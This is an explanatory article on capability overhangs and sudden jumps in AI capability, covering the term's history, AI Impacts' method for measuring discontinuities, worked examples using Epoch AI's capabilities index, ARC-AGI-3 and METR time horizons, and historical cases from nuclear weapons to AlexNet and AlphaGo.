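# Capability overhang and rapid jumps in AI capability

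## What an overhang is and how it differs from a jump

In artificial intelligence, an overhang is unused potential that a single missing ingredient can quickly release. It may lie in computers that no existing program can exploit, in an AI system's unnoticed abilities, or in products that people have bought but barely use. Forecasters and safety researchers adopted the idea because it is one way to explain how AI could advance slowly for years and then improve greatly in one step.

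An overhang is a stock of unrealized performance, which can grow for a long time without any observable effect. A jump is an event in which performance gains more in one step than the earlier trend on the same measure would suggest, by a large margin. An overhang causes a jump when the missing ingredient arrives and most of the stock turns into performance at once. This is a common account of AI progress, but some jumps happen without an overhang, and some overhangs are used up too slowly to cause a jump.

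### Terms from the training of AI systems

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers. Training is the automatic process of adjusting those numbers until the program's outputs fit a body of examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of data, mostly text, piece by piece. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) described pretraining as a recent technique for creating capable general-purpose models such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Post-training then shapes what the pretrained model does, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs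 over others.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score depends partly on elicitation, which is any method that draws out abilities a model already has, such as a better prompt, access to tools or more time to reason. *AI #57*, a round-up of AI news, points out that testing a model with minimal software around it shows only what the model can do with minimal software. The line between elicitation and post-training is blurry, because a short round of further training (fine-tuning) may add an ability or bring out one the model already had.

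### Three stocks with one name

People use the word "overhang" for three different things. In a hardware overhang, enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them arrives. Copying software takes little time, so the number of running systems can then grow quickly. A capability overhang consists of abilities that a trained model already has but that nobody has yet drawn out or noticed. Better elicitation brings them out without new chips or pretraining. A deployment gap is the difference between what released systems can do and what people and firms use them for. It usually closes slowly, because users have to learn unfamiliar tools and firms have to reorganise work.

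Some of these stocks are also easier to measure than others. An analyst can count chips and survey users, but has no comparable way to count abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

### How the word moved from hardware to models to users

The hardware sense came first. In late 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself explosively, an exchange later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In his post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared the processors of the day, which ran about two billion sequential steps a second, with neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. He suspected that a mid-sized cluster with the right program could think far faster than a person, so that "getting AI right could produce a huge, discontinuous jolt". One reader replied that comparing serial speeds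 is misleading because the brain does its real work in parallel. Yudkowsky was already using "overhang" more broadly, applying it also to experimental data that people had gathered but failed to use efficiently.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, used the idea to make an argument about timing, which Sandberg (2010) summarised for a general audience in *Why early singularities are softer*. If hardware is the last obstacle to human-level AI, the first such system will run on roughly the largest machine its makers can afford. They will have little left over for extra copies, and further growth will be limited by the growth of hardware. If software is the last obstacle, hardware will have passed the necessary level years earlier and kept improving, so as soon as the program works, its makers can run many copies of it, or a faster or larger version.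 Sandberg concluded that an early arrival should be gradual and a late one sharp. The argument assumes that the software arrives more or less whole. If it comes in partial versions that are each useful, developers will put the hardware to work along the way.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a "computing overhang" in 2012, meaning much the same thing. Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave overhangs a place in a general model of AI progress in his book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out the model as an equation:

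Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In these terms, an overhang is a stretch of low recalcitrance. For example, a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines, or a system that had learned to read could quickly absorb the whole internet.

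A participant in the same reading group asked why either resource, text or hardware, would still be unused at that point. A system that reads at human level has presumably learned to do so by reading a great deal, and a team that can buy cheap, helpful hardware will normally have bought it already. Another participant suggested that a system might be unable to use such resources until it crosses a threshold, but conceded that the overhang would not explain the threshold itself. Pretraining has since supported the objection about text, because developers train a model on enormous amounts of written material as the very first step. Hardware is a harder case, because how much of it a developer can use depends on the algorithm.

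The most often quoted definition of a hardware overhang comes from *Hardware overhang* (2018), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists "by the time the software to ...". If the owners of that hardware use it to run AI, there will probably be many powerful systems as soon as there is one. AI Impacts also described the reverse order, in which the software comes before cheap hardware, so the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare for a while.

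With large language models, "overhang" came to refer to abilities that a working model already has but people do not yet know about. In March 2023, the week OpenAI announced its model GPT-4, Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 321* that the model "has a capability overhang", as GPT-3 had before it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a former OpenAI employee, meant that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what GPT-4 could do, so they could not know all the ways it could be misused.

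In January 2026, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) changed the term's meaning again, defining the capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that people, businesses and countries actually get from them at scale. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a report published three days later, tries to measure this deployment gap. OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens (the units of text a model produces while working towards an answer) used by subscribers to one paid plan, and found that a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. This figure compares users with one another but doesn't estimate what the systems could do for them, which is why OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy. Osborne (2026), introducing the report for OpenAI in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, described the overhang as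 lying between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else, which changes the meaning to inequality among users. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that heavier use would primarily benefit OpenAI, and that the company equates more reasoning with more productivity.

Well before OpenAI's version, people in the field had complained that the word meant too many things. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum post in circulation by April 2023, reports that researchers used several definitions at once, and that the author's friends gave different answers when asked. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considered that definition useless, because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, and because it makes no difference whether the condition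 holds. The post suggests a better definition, which is how far developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. One reader replied with at least seven things he used the term for, including the chance that a small group far from the biggest computers makes a breakthrough, and the difference between the computing power needed to build a system and the power needed to run it. The post mainly recommends dropping the term or defining it at each use. Saying what is unused (hardware, trained abilities, released products) removes most of the confusion.

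### Why a lagging factor holds back the others

A rough formula connects the stocks. Let performance be the product of hardware, algorithms and elicitation:

P = H × A × E

H is the available hardware, A is the useful work the algorithm gets from each unit of hardware, and E is the share of the resulting ability that people draw out. A low value of any factor scales down what the others contribute, so if E is one half, every improvement in chips delivers half of what it could.

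An overhang builds up when one factor cannot keep pace with another. In the simplest case, an algorithm can spread its work over only a certain number of chips. If more chips are added beyond that limit, each chip does less useful work and the total stays the same. If the factors were independent, multiplying them would not create an overhang, because each gain in hardware would improve performance immediately. The invented numbers below show an example of this limit.

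| Stage | H | A | E | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Hardware grows tenfold, the algorithm cannot use it | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| An algorithm arrives that can | 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Users find better ways to draw out the model's abilities | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

Performance stays flat for a long stretch and then rises tenfold in a single release, but on the original 100 units of hardware the new algorithm does no better than the old one. The size of the rise depends on how long hardware had been growing unused. Someone who plotted only performance would miss this and probably credit the new algorithm with the whole rise. If the same algorithm had arrived when hardware stood at 200, performance would only have doubled, which illustrates Sandberg's argument about early and late arrivals. The last row shows the release of a capability overhang, in which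 performance doubles again with the same chips and model.

The formula is a way to keep track of the factors, not a law. Nobody can observe E directly, because that would require knowing everything a model can do. The factors also influence one another, since an algorithm that uses hardware well gives developers a reason to buy more of it.

### Jumps without overhangs, and overhangs without jumps

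A developer can produce a jump by spending more. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) argues that these models grow predictably more capable as investment increases, even without targeted innovation. It reproduces an OpenAI chart in which one measure of performance follows a consistent trend as training compute increases by a factor of ten billion, from a small prototype to GPT-4. A company that builds a new data centre and trains a model with, for example, a hundred times the compute of its predecessor can therefore expect a much better model, even if there was no unused potential beforehand. Clark attributed GPT-4's gains on hard benchmarks to this kind of scaling, with a bigger model and more data. Such a release can look like a break in the trend when performance is plotted by date, even though it may fit the trend for training compute.

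Whether a large training run involves an overhang depends on where the hardware came from. If the developer had to order the chips and wait for the data centre to be built, it had no unused stock to draw on. If the chips were already doing less valuable work in its data centres, the run drew on an existing stock, and the developer already had a compute overhang by the definition proposed in *Taboo “compute overhang”*.

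All three stocks can be released slowly. In the example above, four successive algorithms, each able to use about 1.8 times as much hardware as the one before, would together release the whole tenfold gain. If they arrived over several years, none of them need stand out from the trend. Clark expected GPT-4's hidden abilities to emerge gradually too. He called the first applications "the comparatively dumb ones" and thought that users would collectively find the rest over months and years. Deployment gaps may be the slowest to close. By OpenAI's count, 19% of the monthly active users on its paid plan for companies had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning. People who take up those functions one by one may get much more out of a model without any change in its benchmark scores.

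## How the size of a jump is measured

Measuring a jump requires deciding what the earlier trend was and choosing a unit for how far the jump exceeds it. Benchmark points are a poor unit because a point means something different on every benchmark. AI Impacts wanted a unit that would work equally well for ship sizes, explosives and cotton gins, so it counted how many years of progress at the earlier rate each jump represented.

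### Years of progress at the old rate

The calculation in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the number of years by which a new value arrived early:

Jump in years = (new value − value the old trend predicted for that date) / old yearly rate

In AI Impacts' example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The old trend predicted 610, so the extra 190 units equal 95 years of progress at the old rate.

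AI Impacts reports a discontinuity when a jump equals more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and calls it large if it equals a hundred years or more. A researcher then judges whether the new value clearly departs from an established trend, because a surprising point is weak evidence of a jump if the earlier data were sparse or erratic. Discontinuities that pass this test are called "robust". *I. The search for discontinuities* covers 37 trends and reports ten events that were both large and robust.

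Most of the judgement in measuring a jump lies in deciding what the old trend was. AI Impacts treats a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and leans towards exponential in doubtful cases. The old rate is the average rate of progress between the first and last points of a chosen period, which may leave out an earlier stretch of flat progress. There must be at least two points before the jump. One fast step does not change the expected rate, but after two in a row AI Impacts usually treats the faster pace as the new trend.

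The formula also allows for time without progress, so if a measure stalls for a century and then makes up all the lost ground at once, the jump is zero. Similarly, when better software puts unused hardware to work, performance may only return to its old trend, and the method will find no discontinuity even though the rise was sudden. If an analyst instead took the flat stretch as the old trend, the old rate would be zero and the size of the jump would be undefined.

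The result also depends on what the analyst measures. A new cotton gin might change the amount of cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning it or the number of injuries, and each of these has its own trend. AI Impacts excluded measures that someone could invent just to show a jump, such as seltzer deliveries to one street after a household there finds a cheap shop.

### A worked case: OpenAI's first reasoning models

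The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single score, which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. In the edition of the index that Epoch AI used for models up to June 2026, GPT-4 (released on 14 March 2023) scores 125.8 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June 2024) scores 130.0. OpenAI's o1-preview followed on 12 September 2024 with 135.9. It was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The calculation for o1-preview is:

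- Old rate: (130.0 − 125.8) / 1.27 years = 3.31 points a year
- Predicted score: 130.0 + 3.31 × 0.23 years = 130.76
- Excess: 135.9 − 130.76 = 5.14 points
- Jump: 5.14 / 3.31 = about 1.6 years

This is far below the ten-year cut-off. To reach it, o1-preview would have needed a score of about 164, higher than any model had achieved by mid-August 2026. A cut-off that suits ships and explosives is therefore too coarse for AI. Ten years of progress at the old rate covers nearly everything that has happened since, and a jump can fall far short of the cut-off yet still amount to more than a year of progress at that rate.

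The measured size of a jump also changes a lot with the baseline. All rows of the table below except the first use a later edition of the index, in which Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2 and o1-preview a score of 135.8.

| Baseline | Old rate, points a year | Predicted score | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earlier edition | 3.3 | 130.8 | 1.6 years |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, later edition | 3.0 | 130.7 | 1.7 years |
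| Line through ten record-setting models without reasoning, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 132.6 | 0.5 years |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 132.6 | 0.3 years |

The measured size of the jump depends heavily on the period chosen, because the record barely rose in the year after GPT-4 and then rose quickly in the spring of 2024. Starting the trend at GPT-4 includes that slow year, while starting it at Claude 3 Opus excludes it and gives a jump of about three months. The choice of edition hardly affects the result.

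The line through ten models uses more data, but five of those models came out after o1-preview, so nobody could have drawn it at the time. Epoch AI calculated a range around this line that should contain the next record-setting score nine times out of ten. In mid-September 2024 the range was about 127 to 138, which includes o1-preview's score. On this evidence, the model was ahead of the trend but not clearly outside the usual scatter.

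The progress that followed o1-preview was more unusual than o1-preview itself. In December 2024 the full o1 model scored 142.7, about 0.8 years earlier than the average rate between GPT-4 and o1-preview would predict, which made two fast steps in a row. Under AI Impacts' practice for faster growth, later models would have to beat the new pace to count as jumps. Epoch AI puts that pace at 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models. Much of the change was therefore in the slope of the trend, which a formula for single steps doesn't measure.

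### How the index puts models and benchmarks on one scale

All of these figures assume that a point of ECI means roughly the same thing at 126 as at 160. Benchmark scores do not have this property. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model that Epoch AI uses to get around the problem. It gives each AI model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

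Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The curve relating a model's ability to its benchmark score is logistic, which means it is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat at the top. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

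With a slope of 1, equal steps of ability give very unequal steps of score:

| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.1% | |
| −3 | 5% | 5 percentage points |
| +1 | 73% | 68 percentage points |
| +5 | 99% | 26 percentage points |

Each row adds four units of ability, but the score barely changes at first, then rises sharply, then rises more slowly. This pattern can appear even when the pace of progress is constant. It also doesn't require pass-or-fail scoring of single tasks, which can make progress look abrupt too.

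Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared without sharing a benchmark, as long as other models connect them. If one model took an easy test and another took a hard one, the scores of several models that took both show how much harder the second test is. The fit only fixes relative positions, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

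A single number cannot describe every ability. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and lower on one that involves images. Most models score near zero on new benchmarks at first, where the curve is flat and the data provide little information about how hard the tasks are, so the fit tends to overestimate their difficulty. Adding benchmarks can also shift the scores of old models, because each addition requires a new fit. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), seven newly tracked benchmarks began to feed into the index that summer.

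### A benchmark that moved much faster than the index

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently an AI system learns new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs it, reports a best score of 0.50% at the test's release in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's Standard harness, the neutral software through which a model takes the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports a score of 99.9% with a different harness.

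The logistic curve suggests that log-odds are a better way to compare these steps. The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the share of the test passed divided by the share failed. If the curve is right, log-odds rise in proportion to ability.

| Date | Score | Gain in score | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0.50% | | −5.3 | |
| July 2026 | 30.16% | 29.7 percentage points | −0.8 | 4.5 |
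| September 2026 | 62.7% | 32.5 percentage points | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The first interval lasted about four months and the second about six weeks. The score rose more than three times as fast per month in the second interval, while the log-odds rose by about one unit a month in both. The choice of scale also matters when the jump is measured in years of progress. A straight line through the March and July scores predicts about 40% for early September, which makes GPT-6 Astra look three months early. A straight line through the log-odds predicts about 66%, slightly more than the model scored.

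Three scores from different models are not enough to establish a steady pace, and the first is a weak baseline because a tiny difference in a score near zero changes the log-odds a lot. If the March score had been 0.25%, the first gain would have been 5.1.

Even in log-odds, ARC-AGI-3 scores rose much faster than general ability seems to have. The ECI trend of 14 to 15 points a year amounts to about 7 points between March and September. Claude Opus 5, the model that took ARC-AGI-3 to 30%, scores 161.6 in the later edition of Epoch AI's index, about two points below the trend for its release date. That wasn't a record, since Claude Fable 5, released in June, had already reached 162.5.

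Both observations could be true if the curve for ARC-AGI-3 were extremely steep. For a 7-point gain in ECI to raise the log-odds by 5.8, each point would have to add about 0.8. One unit on Ho and colleagues' original scale corresponds to roughly 24 ECI points, so the slope they assigned to WinoGrande is about 0.04 per point. The ARC-AGI-3 curve would have to be about twenty times steeper, which would mean that nearly all of its puzzles were about equally hard for a model.

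It seems more likely that at least part of the rise came from abilities that matter especially for this kind of test. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* supports this, reporting that Claude Opus 5 had its widest benchmark lead on a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, a description that fits ARC-AGI-3. If so, the gain was real and rapid but narrow, and an index of many benchmarks would dilute it.

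### Detecting a change of pace

A change of pace is harder to spot than a single large step, because the first few models after the change look like ordinary scatter. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly the index could detect such a change using simulated data, where they knew the true pace of progress. In their main example, the ability of new models rose steadily until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while benchmark difficulty kept rising at the old pace. They added random noise and gave each model scores on a quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimated the abilities from those scores alone and fitted a line with one bend to the leading models, without fixing the date of the bend in advance. They counted an acceleration if the slope after the bend was more than a set multiple of the slope before it.

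The procedure detected the doubled pace about three months after it began. Noise had the largest effect on this delay. Raising it from half to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and a fourfold speed-up was only slightly quicker to detect than a doubling.

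The procedure also often gave false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and that the procedure never misses a true doubling. After an alarm, the chance of a real doubling would be only about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

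On real data, the procedure placed a bend in April 2024, after which the leading models improved 1.95 times as fast as before, just short of the doubling that Ho and colleagues had set as their threshold. Epoch AI also dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, and reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon (a measure based on the length of tasks) in October of that year. A false alarm is less likely because both measures sped up within months of each other, although they partly reflect the same models. The bend in the index came about five months before o1-preview, so reasoning models cannot explain the start of the acceleration unless the estimated date is too early.

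A single release is much weaker evidence. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that appeared to be on trend on Epoch AI's index. On Anthropic's own version of the index, it represented about six months of progress in two months, which is a four-month jump by AI Impacts' formula. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's version contains more coding and more multi-step tasks. A reader pointed out that the two results were less independent than they looked, because the Epoch score was an estimate converted from Anthropic's figures. Todd thought the jump was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute, and that one data point should barely change estimates of the trend.

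### The time horizon and its ceiling

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in a more natural unit: the time a task takes a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR estimates this from software tasks. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, so the two measures rank models in largely the same order.

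Time horizons have grown exponentially, so the size of a jump, measured in months ahead of the trend, depends on the doubling time. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. Its January 2026 update added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and according to *METR Time Horizons*, it shows horizons doubling about every three and a half months since 2024. A model with twice the predicted horizon is one doubling ahead, which would make it seven months early by the old trend and about three and a half months early by the new one.

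The size of a jump also depends on the success rate used to measure it. Todd found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at 50%, but on it or slightly below it at 80%. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% figures seemed to have returned to a slower pace after OpenAI's o3 model, and some suspected that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. A jump that appears at only one success rate deserves some suspicion, because the 50% and 80% figures had previously risen together.

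A time horizon has no maximum, unlike a test score, but METR's ability to measure it is limited by its supply of long tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model often fails. According to Todd, the longest task in the set takes a person about 30 hours. If a model can do most of the long tasks, there are few failures to use, so its estimated horizon depends heavily on a handful of results or on extending the curve beyond the data. METR's tasks could not have been used to establish a horizon of around 40 hours, so Todd based that estimate for Claude Mythos on its score on Anthropic's index.

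By May 2026, METR was calling measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Extending reliable measurement to the longest task, at 30 hours, would add less than one doubling, or about three months of progress at the recent pace. Above the reliable range, the measure cannot distinguish a jump from ordinary progress. A model with a true horizon of 200 hours would be almost a year ahead of one with a horizon of 20 hours, but METR's tasks could give both the same result of "at least 16 hours".

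## Jumps in the history of technology, computing and early deep learning

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) began collecting cases of technologies that had jumped ahead of their past trends, to provide a starting point for forecasts about AI. If such jumps are common in other technologies, a jump in AI needs less special explanation.

### From ninety suggestions to ten events

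The project gathered around ninety suggestions, many in response to questions on Facebook and Quora. It offered a reward for good examples, between $50 and $500 according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. The researchers then looked for dated records and set aside many suggestions for which they found no usable data. About fifty remain unexamined or unfinished. The rest led to 37 trends, or 38 by the project's later count, in about 21 areas of technology.

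In these trends, 63 events put at least one measure more than ten years ahead of schedule. Only 15 of them were robust, including the ten large ones in this table.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
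| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
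| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

The five smaller events, each worth between ten and a hundred years of progress, were the warship *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), pellets that a rocket shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa (2009).

### Nuclear weapons and the first Atlantic flight

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT are needed to do the same job as one kilogram of it. This figure rose from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate if the earlier growth is treated as exponential, and more than 3,000 years if the trend is linear or leaves out early gunpowder. AI Impacts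 thinks the direct cause was the enormous gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei, though people often credit the chain reaction, which needs a critical mass of material.

The jump seems to disappear when measured by explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 to make per ton of TNT equivalent, or about $111,000 including development, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. The comparison is rough because the bomb price covers the whole weapon and the TNT price covers only the explosive. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano found that nuclear weapons and firebombing had a similar cost per death during the war, but that nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper by 1950.

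Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until June 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best liner. Katja Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that liners averaged only around 1909. With enough range, it would have beaten the ships' trend by just six years. Aircraft grew faster over the next 16 years, but none of that progress counted towards the Atlantic record because they could not yet fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so. The flight is therefore a clear case of an overhang outside computing, with speed as the unused potential and range as the missing requirement.

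Someone tracking aircraft speed and range separately could have predicted the jump. Grace makes the same point about missiles. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first missile to cross was therefore bound to break the record by a wide margin unless aircraft had already become that fast.

### What the large cases share, and how AI Impacts chose them

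Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are useful qualities other than the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship. Counting the less convincing jumps, the 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Four of the ten largest events involved crossing the Atlantic, where a new technology cannot enter the record until it has the range to make the crossing.

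Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change came with a jump. The highest known temperature at which a material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a warning of more fast progress.

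The causes of the jumps vary a lot. Nuclear weapons and the superconductor came from new physics, but the eight trends closest to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps. The *Great Eastern* was apparently built because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a giant ship was a good idea, and it lost money for years. The size of its jump also depends on the assumed trend. Warship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and if that growth is taken as the trend, the jump shrinks from 400 years of progress to between 11 and 13.

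These cases don't show how often jumps happen in technology generally, because people nominated them for looking abrupt. AI Impacts expects the collection to be heavily skewed towards large jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress. AI Impacts offers this figure only as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Trends averaged about one such jump every thousand years, or a 2% chance in any twenty-year period.

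The survey covered two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and neither had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress. This is only weakly reassuring, because a ten-year cut-off would miss smaller jumps that are still large for AI.

### The Earth Simulator, 2002

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations, a test called Linpack. IBM's ASCI White had led three lists in a row, with a best speed of about 7.2 trillion calculations a second. In June 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator entered the list at 35.86 trillion. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004* calls the leap unparalleled in the list's history. Dyck (2002), in *NEC Builds Worlds Fastest System*, noted that the machine had as much computing power as the next 12 systems combined.

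Supercomputer speeds grow exponentially, so the jump has to be measured as a ratio. KurzweilAI's *TOP500 List of World’s Fastest Supercomputers Released* (2002) gives the combined speed of all 500 machines as 222 trillion calculations a second, up from 134.4 trillion six months earlier. Without the Earth Simulator, the new total would have been about 186 trillion, which implies growth of 92% a year. At that pace, the fivefold gain from ASCI White to the Earth Simulator would have taken about 2.5 years. ASCI White had reached its best speed only a year earlier, so the Earth Simulator was about a year and a half ahead of the trend.

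The fastest individual machines then improved more slowly than the list as a whole. In June 2004 the Earth Simulator's fastest rival in TOP500 (2004) was Thunder, an American machine that ran at 19.9 trillion calculations per second, 2.8 times the speed of ASCI White three years before. Measured against this slower trend, which nobody could have known in 2002, the Earth Simulator arrived almost four years early.

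TOP500's *November 2002* (2002) lists theoretical peak speeds that help to explain the gain. The Earth Simulator's peak was 3.3 times that of ASCI White, and it reached 88% of its peak on the test, compared with 59% for ASCI White. More hardware accounts for a factor of 3.3, and better use of it for a factor of 1.5. According to IPSJ Computer Museum's *Earth Simulator*, the machine had 640 nodes on a single network, and each node had eight vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once.

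The Earth Simulator, a very large vector supercomputer, raised the record ahead of schedule but did not change the direction of the field. It used an older approach that dated from the 1960s and 1970s, while most rivals joined up large numbers of ordinary processors. It stayed on top for five lists, until an IBM machine overtook it in the autumn of 2004. By then, Tech Monitor reported, second place belonged to a NASA machine with 10,160 Intel processors, and only 21 vector machines remained on the list.

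### AlexNet, 2012

ImageNet was an annual contest in which programs labelled photographs, with five guesses for each. The winning program was wrong on 28.2% of images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, which was wrong on 16.4%. (The often-cited figure of 15.3% is for a version trained on extra images.) Every other team had an error rate above 25%.

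AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that the jump equalled three years of progress at the earlier rate, if progress is measured by the error itself. Going from 2% error to 1% is probably harder than going from 50% to 49%, so AI Impacts also used the logarithm of the error, which gives four years, and its reciprocal, which gives six. All three figures are based on a single year of earlier progress, so a slightly lower winning error in 2011 would have made the jump look much smaller.

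AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, a program that passes small filters over an image and learns from examples which features those filters should detect. Researchers using the older approach designed these features by hand. Manning's *The AlexNet Moment* puts that approach's error at around 26%. Convolutional networks were not new, since the well-known LeNet dated from 1998. Unlike earlier researchers, the Toronto team had over a million labelled training images and graphics processors (GPUs) made for video games, which could train a much larger network in about a week.

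By 2013 nearly all the leading entries in the contest were deep convolutional networks. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* reports an error of 4.5% by 2015, slightly better than its benchmark for a skilled person. The error fell by 9% in the year before AlexNet, by 36% in AlexNet's year, and then by an average of about 35% a year until 2015. AlexNet therefore started a new trend, much as the 1987 superconductor did.

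### AlphaGo and its successors, 2015 to 2017

Go is a board game with too many possible positions for a program to search them all. Before AlphaGo, the best programs played like strong amateurs and needed a head start to beat professionals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that Go programs were improving by about one amateur grade a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade.

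In October 2015, AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that it also won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It gave the strongest of them, Crazy Stone, a four-stone head start and still won 77% of those games. One stone corresponds to roughly one amateur grade, so AlphaGo was more than four years ahead of the pace that Bostrom described. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. This was about eight years earlier than Bostrom's loose forecast of a decade implied.

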